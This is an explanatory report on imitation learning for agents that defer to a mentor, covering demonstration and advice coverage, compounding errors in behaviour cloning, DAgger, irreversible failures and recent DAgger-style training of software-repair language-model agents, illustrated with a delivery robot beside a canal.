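# What deferring agents can guarantee in situations their mentor never demonstrated

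## What does it mean for a mentor to cover a situation?

Imitation learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or an autonomous program, by showing it how someone else does a task. In this report, the *mentor* is whoever demonstrates the task, also called the expert, demonstrator, teacher or advisor in research papers. The mentor is usually a person but can be an older program that people already trust. Some agents only copy what the mentor did in the past, while others can also stop and ask what the mentor would do now. Both designs appeal to people who want agents to do risky work, since a surgical robot should not have to learn which actions are harmful by harming patients.

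A mentor protects a deferring agent only in situations that the mentor's behaviour or advice covers. Researchers have proved several guarantees for such agents, and each depends on an assumption about what the mentor covers.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose. For a simple robot, it might be a position and a speed. In the most general models, such as the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), it is the whole history of actions and observations, which never repeats. Even under a narrower definition, an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, as *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out. Because nearly every state is new in this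 strict sense, a *novel state* here means one that differs enough from every state in which the agent has seen the mentor act. Someone has to decide how much difference is enough.

### A robot beside a canal

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a path beside a canal, and nobody can restore it if it falls in. For some weeks a human operator drives it by remote control, always down the middle of the path. A recording is made of what the robot's cameras show and how the operator steers at each moment. The operator never drives the robot on the path's edge or on the grass bank below it, so the recording contains nothing about how to steer there. Then the robot starts driving itself, and one day it turns a little late and two of its wheels end up on the edge.

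What happens next depends on whether the robot can ask the mentor. Under *behaviour cloning* it cannot. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect pairs of states and actions, often by having a person steer the agent directly, and then adjust the agent's policy until its actions in the recorded states match the mentor's as closely as possible. On the edge this policy still produces a steering angle, because it produces one for any camera image, but the training data did not determine what that angle should be. The gap between the states in the training data and the states the agent meets when it acts is called *covariate shift*. This gap can grow, since each error may carry the agent further from the recorded states.

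Other agents can make a *query*, which is a request that the mentor choose or reveal the action for the current state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) analyses a design in which the mentor takes the action and the agent observes it and its result. In other designs, the mentor names an action and the agent carries it out. When the mentor answers matters more than who carries out the action. Some training methods let the agent finish a run and only then ask the mentor to mark the right action for each state along the way. That improves the next run but comes too late to keep a robot out of the water during the current one.

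### Three conditions behind one word

Saying that the operator "covers" the edge of the path could mean that the recording includes it, or that the operator would know what to do there. Whether the robot will ask the operator is a third, separate condition. A guarantee may need one, two or all three of these conditions.

*Demonstration coverage* holds when the states the agent will reach are represented among those in which it observed the mentor. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give this a precise form. Take the share of time the learner spends in a state *s* and divide it by the share the mentor spends there. Coverage requires a fixed number *C* that this ratio never exceeds:

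P_learner(s) / P_expert(s) ≤ C for every state s.

For the canal operator, the share of time on the edge is zero, so the ratio is infinite if the robot spends any time there. Suppose a less careful operator spends 0.1% of the driving time on the edge, and the robot, once on its own, spends 2% of its time there. The ratio is then 20. If the robot's policy is always wrong on the edge and right everywhere else, it errs 0.1% of the time on the operator's driving, which looks excellent, but 2% of the time on its own. A finite *C* limits this effect, because the error rate on the agent's states can be at most *C* times the rate on the mentor's. But a large *C* may still allow too many errors for a robot driving beside deep water.

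The ratio depends on the agent as well as the mentor. A flawless copy of the careful operator, on the same path in the same conditions, would never leave the middle, so the recording would cover it completely, but the same recording fails to cover a copy that turns late. The shares are long-run frequencies, so a short recording can miss a state that the mentor occasionally visits. Spencer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data.

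*Advice coverage* is the condition that the mentor, if asked, is available and gives a safe action in whatever state the agent has reached. Kosoy assumes the safety half of this condition in a theorem. In every state, the mentor must take only actions that avoid traps, meaning states that permanently destroy long-run value, and must have at least some small fixed probability of taking one of the best actions. Kosoy calls these assumptions relatively mild, and they probably are in states familiar to the mentor, but they also cover states the mentor would never have steered into. The canal operator, for example, would have to know which way to turn the wheels from a camera image of wet grass and a tilted horizon, and weeks of uneventful driving down the middle are poor evidence of that skill.

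Availability is easier to overlook because the mathematics tends to leave it out. If a model represents the mentor as a function from states to actions, the mentor always answers, and does so instantly. Human operators go home, lose the radio link or answer too late. Spencer and colleagues regard live querying as impractical in many settings for a similar reason, since it requires people to make quick, mentally demanding corrections.

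Finally, permission to ask is not enough, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) stress in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, because the agent also needs some way to decide when to ask. It can keep several models of the mentor and ask when they disagree about the next action. It can also measure how far the current state is from states in which the mentor has already answered, and ask when the distance is too large. A person could also watch the robot and interrupt, but then the person, rather than the agent, has to notice when help is needed. Asking at every step would avoid the problem, but the operator would be driving the robot all day again, so most of this research also requires that queries become rare over time.

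Each condition can fail while the other two hold:

| What happens on the path | Does the recording include the edge? | Can the operator give a safe answer? | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator always kept to the middle. The robot stops on the edge and asks, and the operator backs it out slowly. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The operator often drove on the edge and recovered. The robot asks, but the radio link is down. | Yes | No | Yes |
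| The operator often drove on the edge and is at the controls now. The robot has copied the recoveries badly and drives on without asking. | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the robot that gets its answer is reasonably safe, even though it has no recording of the edge. The robot whose radio is down must rely on its copy of the operator's recoveries, which might be good enough. The robot that drives on can still end up in the canal, despite having a good recording and a good operator. In the original example, the operator never left the middle, so the robot has no recoveries to copy. It has to ask and get a safe answer.

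### Why the agent cannot simply try an action and see

A robot on the edge could, in principle, learn which way to steer by trying different directions. Much of machine learning works this way. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. That is reasonable in a simulator, or wherever the agent can start again after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has "only one car to burn".

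The problem is *catastrophe*, which here means harm that no later action can repair. Losing one delivery robot counts, even if the loss is small by outside standards. Small risks of catastrophe accumulate in a way that ordinary mistakes do not, because good driving on other trips cannot make up for losing the robot. If each trip carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling into the canal, the robot's chance of surviving a thousand trips is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

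Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state with high reward forever and the other to a state with low reward forever, but nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. The agent cannot safely take or ignore an untried action, because it may lead to either state. Trying one would reveal the answer, but too late for the agent to use it.

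Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* described this problem in 2000, before it was named. It gives two possible worlds that differ only in which first output leads to reward ("heaven"). Whatever a system outputs first, it scores nothing in one of the worlds, so no system can do well in both. More computing power does not help, because the system lacks the information to tell which world it is in. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it still loses half of the available reward on average in each world.

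*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result about agents designed so that their behaviour eventually becomes optimal in any environment a computer could simulate. Unless the real environment offers near-perfect reward forever, such an agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses any real opportunity to bring about its own destruction. This holds however carefully the agent explores, because it has to keep trying everything, including whatever would destroy it.

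A mentor supplies the missing information, so the agent doesn't need to run the experiment. If the operator knows which side of the robot the water is on, one answer settles the choice. A recording would settle it too if the operator had ever been recorded facing the same choice.

### What the guarantees measure and assume

Most of the guarantees concern *regret*, which here means how much worse the agent does than the mentor would have done. Plaut and colleagues define it by imagining two separate runs from the same starting point, one with the mentor acting throughout and one with the agent, and subtracting the agent's expected total reward from the mentor's. Suppose each step in Heaven earns 1 and each step in Hell earns 0. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, then over *T* steps the regret is *T* − 1, almost the largest possible value. (The two runs share only the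 starting state.)

The separate runs are essential. An alternative is to score each of the agent's decisions by what was still achievable from its position at the time. An agent in Hell would then score perfectly after its first step, because every action there is equally good. Hutter's paper defended something like this as the fairer standard, because a system that lacked the information to choose well deserves only mild blame for one wrong choice. That seems right for measuring blame, but it is a poor measure of safety because a robot could still score well after ending up at the bottom of the canal.

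Regret relative to a mentor does not measure how well the mentor does. If the operator would also have driven into the water, a robot that does the same has zero regret. Many other papers, including Kosoy's, use "regret" to mean the gap in performance between the agent and the best possible policy, which is a more demanding comparison.

The other recurring assumption is *realizability*, which means that the true mentor, or the true environment, is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known list of candidates, which may be infinitely long. Cohen and Hutter assume this of the environment as well. If every candidate on the robot's list steers by the hedge and the real operator steers by the painted line, realizability fails, and the robot may settle on a candidate that is wrong. Realizability does not require the mentor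 to be good, since a reckless operator can also be on the list.

Realizability does not provide coverage either. Suppose the robot's list contains two rules. Both keep to the middle of the path, but on the edge one steers back towards the path and the other drives straight on. The operator follows one of them, so realizability holds. The rules agree in the middle, so both fit the recording perfectly, and more hours of driving there cannot separate them. The robot could tell them apart by querying the operator on the edge.

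## Why do small copying errors carry an agent beyond what the mentor showed?

The robot beside the canal got into trouble by turning a little late. Nearly every copied policy makes errors of this size. Santana's reasons include finite recordings, noisy sensors and human demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot. In many other uses of machine learning, such as labeling photographs, one error doesn't make the next more likely. But a robot's steering error changes what its camera shows at the next step, and the new image may be unlike anything in the recording.

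*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the loss from small copying errors that grows with the square of the task's length.

### One late turn and everything after it

Suppose a trip lasts *T* steps, and the agent's loss is the number of steps where it departs from what the mentor would have done. Let ε be its probability of such an error per step *on the states the mentor visits*. A developer can estimate ε by holding back part of the recording and comparing the agent's actions with it. For simplicity, assume that the mentor always takes the same action in the same state.

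Until its first error, the agent has done exactly what the mentor would have done. It is therefore still in a state the mentor could have reached, and ε still applies, so the probability that the first error comes at step *t* is at most ε. After that error the recording may no longer be any guide. The derivation assumes the worst, which is an error at every remaining step, so a first error at step *t* costs at most *T* − *t* + 1. Adding up over all the steps at which the first error could come gives

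expected cost ≤ ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is usually written as *T*²ε, which is up to twice as large. The larger bound is needed when ε is only an average over the trip, because errors could cluster at the start. For example, with ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, a policy could have a 10% chance of erring at the first step and no chance of a first error later. Its expected cost could then be 10, which equals *T*²ε.

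The canal path comes close to this worst case if the robot can't get back to the middle once it leaves. If the robot errs with probability exactly 0.001 at each step, it is off course at step *t* with probability 1 − 0.999^*t*. Summing this probability over every step of the trip gives the exact expected number of steps off course.

| Steps in the trip | Cost if errors did not compound | Exact expected cost | Bound, ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2 |
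|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 4.89 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 368 | 500.5 |

A trip ten times as long has about 75 times the cost. The bound is looser for the long trip because it counts the probability of a first error at step 900 as the full 0.001, although the robot has probably left the middle by then. For trips of 1,999 steps or more, the bound is useless because it is at least the number of steps, which the cost cannot exceed.

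The result depends on which states ε refers to. If the agent had an error rate of ε on its *own* states, the expected cost would simply be *T*ε. (Spencer and colleagues print the theorem with the error rate on the agent's states, which looks like a slip.)

Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving example that comes close to an error at every remaining step. A car learns to copy a human driver at a yellow light. The driver's previous action predicts the next one almost all the time, so the car learns to repeat whatever it did last. When it brakes by mistake, the braking becomes part of the input to its next decision, and it brakes again. This policy looks excellent when tested on the recorded human driving, because it errs only at the few moments when the driver switched between braking and accelerating.

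### What coverage does to the bound

The coverage ratio is the smallest *C* for which demonstration coverage holds. It turns the error rate on the recording into a limit on the error rate in use. Write err(*s*) for the agent's probability of error in state *s*. Then

error rate in use = Σ P_agent(s) × err(s) = Σ [P_agent(s) / P_mentor(s)] × P_mentor(s) × err(s) ≤ C × ε.

The bracket is at most *C*, and the sum without it is ε, so the expected number of errors over a whole trip is at most *TC*ε. For *C* = 20, ε = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, this bound is 20, compared with 1,000 from *T*²ε.

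A mentor can limit *C* in advance by visiting every state the robot could reach. If the operator spends at least 0.1% of the time in each of them, *C* cannot exceed 1,000, whatever the robot does. This guarantee is weak because for trips of up to 1,000 steps it is no better than the quadratic bound. Regular practice at the edge would give a much stronger guarantee than occasional visits.

Errors also differ in how much loss they cause, so Spencer and colleagues include a number *u*, the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the mentor's policy takes over immediately afterwards. The assumption that *u* is small is called *recoverability*. Their bound on the agent's extra loss is the smaller of *TCu*ε and *T*²ε. If the operator could always drive the robot back to the middle in three steps, *u* would be about 3. If one wrong turn puts the robot in the water, *u* is close to *T*, and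 even perfect coverage (*C* = 1) leaves the bound at about *T*²ε.

Once the agent reaches a state the mentor never entered, *C* is infinite and the bound is useless. The agent may still succeed there if its neural network generalises sensibly from the middle of the path to its edge, but a low error rate on the recording is no longer evidence that it will.

An agent can reach such a state even when everything in view is familiar. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, studied robot arms that had learned to grasp stationary objects. The demonstrations showed the arm halfway towards an object and showed objects in different positions, but never showed the arm halfway towards one position with the object at another. On a task with two bottles, the researchers let two models execute 24 actions and then moved the target.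 Success fell from 100% to 66.7% for one model and 72.9% for the other, while runs in which the target stayed still kept succeeding. The new state came from moving the target rather than from a copying error, but the gap in the demonstrations is the same.

### When longer trips do no extra damage

The quadratic bound describes what happens as trips get longer while ε stays fixed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra instead studied how well an agent can do with a given number of recorded trips. They found that in some settings the length of the trip does not matter.

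Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the theorem. It assumes realizability, with *N* candidate policies. The recording must consist of *n* complete, independent trips. The agent must choose the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which is what minimising the "log loss" amounts to. Finally, the total reward for a trip must lie between 0 and some number *R*. If the mentor always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent falls short of the mentor by at most a constant times

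*R* × log(*N*/δ) / *n*.

A simplified case shows why *T* does not appear in this formula. Suppose every candidate is also deterministic, and the agent picks any candidate that matches every recorded action. A candidate that would disagree with the operator somewhere on a share *p* of trips matches all *n* recorded trips with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a million candidates and 10,000 recorded trips, the chance that any candidate with *p* above about 0.18% matches every trip is less than 1%. This holds whether each trip has 100 steps or 1,000, because one disagreement anywhere eliminates a candidate.

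This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound. Longer trips also contain more recorded actions, so for the same number of trips ε tends to fall as *T* rises. If each bad trip contains one disagreement on the mentor's states, ε is 0.0018/*T*, and *T*²ε is 0.0018*T*, which grows only linearly with *T*. If the only reward is 1 for delivering the parcel, the expected loss is at most 0.0018 however long the path is. The situation is similar for a language model that earns 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, however long its working.

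The bound can still grow with the number of steps, *T*, through *R* or *N*. If every step earns its own reward, *R* grows with *T*. If the mentor might follow an unrelated rule at each step, *N* multiplies with every step, so log *N* also grows with *T*. When both happen, the bound is quadratic in *T* again. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with a finite number of states and a deterministic mentor, an agent that knows exactly how actions change states can reduce this growth from *T*² to *T*^1.5. At 1,000 steps, that is a factor of about 32, ignoring constants.

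Realizability is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy outside a simulator. If the canal operator can see the water but the robot's camera shows only gravel, no policy based on the camera can match the operator everywhere. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that such an agent is bound to make some mistakes and needs to interact with its environment as well as study recordings. That advice is hard to follow when the robot could be lost while interacting. Good results on standard tests are limited evidence about such cases, because Spencer and colleagues found that the popular benchmarks of the time were realizable and that plain behaviour cloning solved them.

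A slightly careless mentor causes a different problem. Sriraman and colleagues consider a mentor who follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from some noise distribution instead. The agent has to match the good policy without the noise. Once η is larger than roughly 1/*T*, the number of recorded trips the agent needs grows exponentially with *T*, even if it knows η and the noise distribution. As a rough illustration, suppose one slip makes the rest of a trip useless for learning. With a 1% slip rate, 37% of 100-step trips have no slips, but only about one in 23,000 trips of 1,000 steps has none. Sriraman and colleagues prove that querying the mentor in states the agent reaches removes the exponential growth.

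Where Foster, Block and Misra's theorem applies, it only limits how often the robot gets to the edge, provided that conditions on the path are the same as during the recording. It doesn't help the robot decide what to do once it is there.

### Steering angles are never exactly right

The elimination argument needs the agent to match the mentor exactly on most trips. That is feasible when the actions are words or chess moves, but not when they are steering angles, which can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner estimates a smooth curve from *n* perfect samples. The learner's typical error shrinks like 1/*n*, but its estimate is still slightly wrong almost everywhere, so it fails the test of exact agreement at every step.

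The agent's error then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow even in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They assume that the system is stable both when left alone and when the mentor controls it, that the mentor is smooth and deterministic, and that the agent does not know how its actions affect the system. The agent's policy must also be "simple", which means that it reacts smoothly to the current state only and that any randomness in it is the same in every state. For some problems of this kind, the agent can make its error on the mentor's states small, but its error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^*T* times that error, up to a cap. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result covers every learning algorithm that produces a simple policy,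 so using the same recordings more cleverly does not help such an algorithm.

The proof uses two possible worlds that produce identical recordings. In a linear version, with one setting of the paper's parameter, each step multiplies the robot's sideways deviation by 1.5 + *k* in the first world and by *k* − 0.875 in the second, where *k* is how strongly the policy reacts to the deviation. The mentor removes the deviation in one step by using *k* = −1.5 in the first world and *k* = 0.875 in the second. But the recordings contain no sideways deviations, so the agent has to guess *k*. Deviations shrink only if *k* is between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first world and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second, and no value satisfies both. With the best compromise, *k* = −0.3125, a deviation grows by 18.75% per step in either world, so one millimetre becomes more than five metres after 50 steps.

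An agent that did nothing would be safe in both worlds, since both are stable when left alone. But the recording shows how the mentor reacts in another direction, and copying that reaction cancels the interaction that was keeping the sideways deviation in check. In the paper's experiments on a system of this type, the learned policies performed worse in use as training went on, even though their error on held-out data fell. Random control signals did better than all of them.

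If the system is unstable when left alone, the growth can reach 2^*T*, again up to a cap, and no policy avoids it, however complex. Better coverage helps. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy avoids exponential growth when the recorded states spread out smoothly in all directions and the mentor's control is stabilising. A mentor whose driving includes small random wobbles could supply such data, but the very steady canal operator could not.

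Some of the 2026 follow-ups look for policies that suffer less from this problem. Many robots now use *action chunking*, where they predict several actions at once and carry them all out before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that, in one setting, errors can grow as 2^*T* for a policy that uses only the current state, but at most in proportion to (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*) for chunks of *k* actions. Over 40 steps, the first expression is about a trillion, while the second is about 59,000 for chunks of eight. The improvement requires the agent to predict the mentor well over the whole chunk. It does not depend on making fewer decisions, because a policy that looks at every step but bases its action on an earlier state achieves the same reduction. Neither kind of policy can react at once to something new, which is a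 drawback beside a canal.

Another option is to round continuous actions to a fixed set of values, which makes exact agreement possible again. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can themselves compound exponentially. But Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with *T* if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a probabilistic form of smoothness.

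The effect of a copying error also depends on the controller that turns the policy's commands into motion. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses the common low-level controllers that push a joint towards a commanded position and damp its motion. The bound on failure depends on the copying error multiplied by how much the controller amplifies it, so a policy with a lower validation error can still fail more often. Stiff, weakly damped settings have the loosest bound. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking validation error against complete runs of the task, which is sensible as long as a failed run would not wreck the robot.

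### A good average can include losing the robot

Suppose a developer has a guarantee that the robot's expected cost is at most 1 on a trip of 1,000 steps. A robot that drifts harmlessly for one step per trip satisfies it, but so does one that drives perfectly for 999 steps and falls into the canal on the last step of *every* trip. The fall adds only 1 to the cost because only one step remains to be counted. The second robot also has an average error rate of 0.001 on the mentor's states.

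The accounting assumes that a new trip starts with a working robot. Cohen and colleagues point out that all earlier formal work on imitation learning made a similar assumption, that the environment restarts after each episode. Their example is an agent that imitates a sales representative by email, where nobody can restart a relationship with a real client. Giving irreversible harm a much larger penalty would make the average more informative, but the same error rate would then give a much weaker bound.

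The per-trip result from Foster, Block and Misra's setting is more useful because it limits how often the robot disagrees with the mentor at all. But if the robot disagrees at least once on 0.18% of trips, independently, its chance of completing 1,000 trips without a disagreement is only about 16%. In the simplified case above, with the same million candidates, reducing the risk of any disagreement over those 1,000 trips to about 1% would take roughly 1.8 million recorded trips. Most disagreements would probably be harmless, but the robot can't identify the harmful ones from the recording.

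## Does asking about the agent's own states close the gap?

More recordings of the operator driving down the middle of the path will not show the robot how to steer on the edge. An obvious alternative is to let the robot drive and have the operator mark the right action for each state it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". DAgger repairs demonstration coverage by adding the agent's own states to the training data. How much that helps depends on how serious a mistake is, because DAgger does not make a fall into the canal easier to undo.

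### Drive, label, retrain

DAgger works in rounds. In the first round the operator drives and the robot trains on the recording, exactly as in behaviour cloning. Every later round has four steps:

1. The robot drives with its current policy, mistakes included.
2. The operator labels each state the robot visited with the action the operator would have taken there.
3. The developer adds these labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
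4. The robot trains a new policy on the whole collection.

At the end, the developer tests the policies from all the rounds and keeps the best one.

The operator can also control the robot some of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy may spend most of a run stuck somewhere a better policy would never go, and labels for that place are of little use later. In the theory, the operator's share of control has to shrink towards zero, because the aim is to collect the states the robot reaches on its own.

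Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, they used a track that floats in space, and a human supplied the correct steering for each image. More human laps did not improve behaviour cloning, because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The mentor always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the recording had no examples of Mario standing right next to one. With DAgger, the agent's own runs supplied those examples, and it learned to get unstuck.

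The mentor in the Mario experiment was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It could simulate the consequences of any action, so unlike most human mentors, it had a good answer wherever Mario was.

### Why the robot eventually runs out of new mistakes

A retrained robot drives differently, so it may reach new states and fail there instead. It isn't obvious that repeated retraining ever converges. Ross and colleagues borrow an argument from *online learning*, the study of algorithms that must commit to a choice before seeing the data used to score it.

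In round *i* the robot commits to a policy π_i. Its driving then determines which states the operator labels. Write L_i(π) for the error rate that any policy π would have on the states from round *i*. DAgger's retraining step picks the policy with the lowest total error over all the rounds so far. For suitable loss functions this strategy has a property called *no regret*: over *N* rounds,

(1/*N*) × [L_1(π_1) + … + L_N(π_N)] ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

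Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N shrinks towards zero as the rounds add up. ("Regret" in this argument is relative to that best single policy rather than to the mentor.)

The left side is the average error rate of the robot's policies, each measured on the states that policy itself reached. At least one policy must do as well as this average. So if some policy can handle all the states collected so far, the robot cannot keep failing at a high rate in new ones forever.

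The argument holds only if ε_N is small, which is a form of realizability, because one policy has to fit the operator's answers in the middle of the path, on the edge and anywhere else the training runs went. If the water does not show up in the robot's camera images, extra rounds will not help. Even with a good camera, ε_N may be larger than the error rate on the original recording, because the data now include awkward states. The usual proof of the no-regret property also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). This is generally false for neural networks, so for most current agents the theorem is a reason to try DAgger but does not guarantee how well it will perform.

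### What one wrong action can cost

An error rate on the agent's own states becomes useful once it limits the total number of steps the robot spends away from the middle of the path. As before, *u* is the most steps that one wrong action can add to this total if the operator drives from then on, and a task is recoverable when *u* stays small, however long the trip is.

To see how *u* enters the bound, suppose the robot drives the first few steps and the operator drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action. If the robot's action matches the operator's, the expected cost stays the same; otherwise it rises by at most *u*. Making *T* of these moves turns a trip driven entirely by the operator into one driven entirely by the robot. If the robot's error rate on its own states is ε, its expected cost therefore exceeds the operator's by at most *uT*ε.

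The example again uses ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100. If a wrong turn never adds more than two steps away from the middle, then *u* = 2 and the bound is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2, which is 50 times smaller than the *T*²ε bound of 10 for behaviour cloning. But if a wrong turn leaves the robot in the water for the rest of the trip, then *u* = 100 and the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, the same as for behaviour cloning. If the error rate is the same at every step, a more careful count gives 5.05, as it did for behaviour cloning.

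DAgger measures errors in the states the agent visits, which reduces the coverage ratio *C* in the earlier bound *TCu*ε to 1. It does not change *u*, a limit that Foster, Block and Misra also note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. In some tasks where *u* grows with *T*, an error rate of κ in a *single state* can produce a performance loss proportional to κ*T*², even if the mentor answers queries there. To keep the loss proportional to *T*, the agent would need an error rate proportional to κ/*T*. On a 100-step trip, that means roughly 0.00001 instead of 0.001.

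The value of *u* depends on the mentor as well as the task. A skilled driver may get the robot off wet grass in two steps, while a less skilled one slides into the canal from the same position. *u* is small there with the first driver and large with the second.

When mistakes are recoverable, asking the mentor for a few labels can replace many recordings. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) constructs a task with a set of "ideal" states and a set of states from which the mentor can recover. The agent acts at random wherever it has no label. To have even odds of falling short of the mentor by less than half the trip's length, behaviour cloning needs a number of recorded trips at least proportional to the trip's length times the number of recoverable states. An agent that combines recordings with at most three labels for states it chooses has at least an even chance of matching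 the mentor. The task is designed to make the difference large, so typical savings are probably much smaller.

### DAgger needs somewhere safe to fail

The number of training rounds in the theorem grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with *T* = 100 that is 200 rounds for *u* = 2 and 10,000 for *u* = 100. So tasks need more training rounds when their mistakes are harder to undo.

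The agent makes mistakes while it practises. When the kart fell off its track, the game put it back in the centre. Suppose instead that every error makes the canal robot fall into the water, where it is lost. With ε = 0.001, a robot using the first copied policy has a 9.5% chance of falling in during a 100-step run, so the developer would lose a robot about every ten runs until the policy improved. Letting the operator drive more would save some robots, but it would also collect fewer of the states where the robot needs help. An agent that can't be reset after a mistake needs a different kind of learning algorithm.

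DAgger also assumes that the mentor can label any state the agent reaches, and its proof assumes that every label is the mentor's true choice. The proof doesn't show that people give good answers in the odd states an agent may reach.

Finally, the mentor usually leaves when training ends. DAgger covers only the states that the robot's policies reached under training conditions. If all the training runs took place in summer, the robot has no labels for icy paths, and it can't ask for any.

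### Two studies of agents that repair software

Unlike on a canal, an agent can fail safely in software, because a developer can give it a copy of a program to break and delete the copy afterwards. The mentor can be a stronger language model, which is available at any hour. Two recent studies adapted DAgger to this setting, and both tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which each repair is scored by running the project's tests.

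In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) first checked whether such agents drift. They took two agents already trained on complete runs by their mentor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For ten problems, they converted each run's whole history up to each turn into a list of numbers, with similar histories getting similar numbers. They then measured the distance between the agents' histories and the mentor's. This distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising more slowly after that. Random subsets of the mentor's own runs stayed close to each other throughout, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the growth. The distance does not measure whether the agents were in a worse position as a result.

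To remedy this, the researchers let the agent start a task and had the mentor take over at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one run, the agent spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the mentor took over, found it, and wrote a working repair. The researchers trained the agent only on the mentor's part of each run, and only on runs whose final repair passed the tests.

Before further training, a 32-billion-parameter agent solved 31.2% of the benchmark. Training on 3,000 additional complete mentor runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on a mixture of nearly the same size, with 961 rescued runs and 2,000 complete runs, raised it to 40.0%. When the agent was also trained on its own turns in the rescued runs, it scored only 31.8%, so its mistakes helped as situations to recover from but not as examples to copy.

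This design still leaves gaps in coverage. The mentor always takes over by turn 30, although tasks can last up to 80 turns and the measured drift keeps growing. Discarding failed runs also removes the states from which even the mentor couldn't recover. Lauffer and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has no known counterpart to DAgger's no-regret guarantee.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the agent or the mentor is chosen at random to act, and the mentor's share of turns declines over training. The mentor also labels every state, whoever acts. The agents had 4 and 8 billion parameters, the mentor had 30 billion, and training used 2,338 software problems. The table gives the share of benchmark problems solved, out of the 466 that the researchers could run.

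| Training method | 4-billion agent | 8-billion agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying complete mentor runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Agent acts alone and learns to match the mentor's word probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Agent starts and the mentor finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Agent and mentor alternate at random, as in DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The third method also asks the mentor about the agent's own states, but for the smaller agent it barely beats copying, so asking was apparently not enough. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a weak agent acting alone often gets into hopeless positions early, so the mentor spends its effort labelling dead ends. When the mentor takes some turns, more of the labelled states lie on the way to a solution. The methods also use different training losses, so the mentor's turns may not account for the whole difference.

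Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4-billion agent's choices differed from the mentor's in states the agent had reached. With plain copying, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 on their scale and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This fits the idea that training on more mentor runs can stop helping, or can hurt, in states the mentor does not visit.

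### Letting the agent or the mentor decide when to intervene

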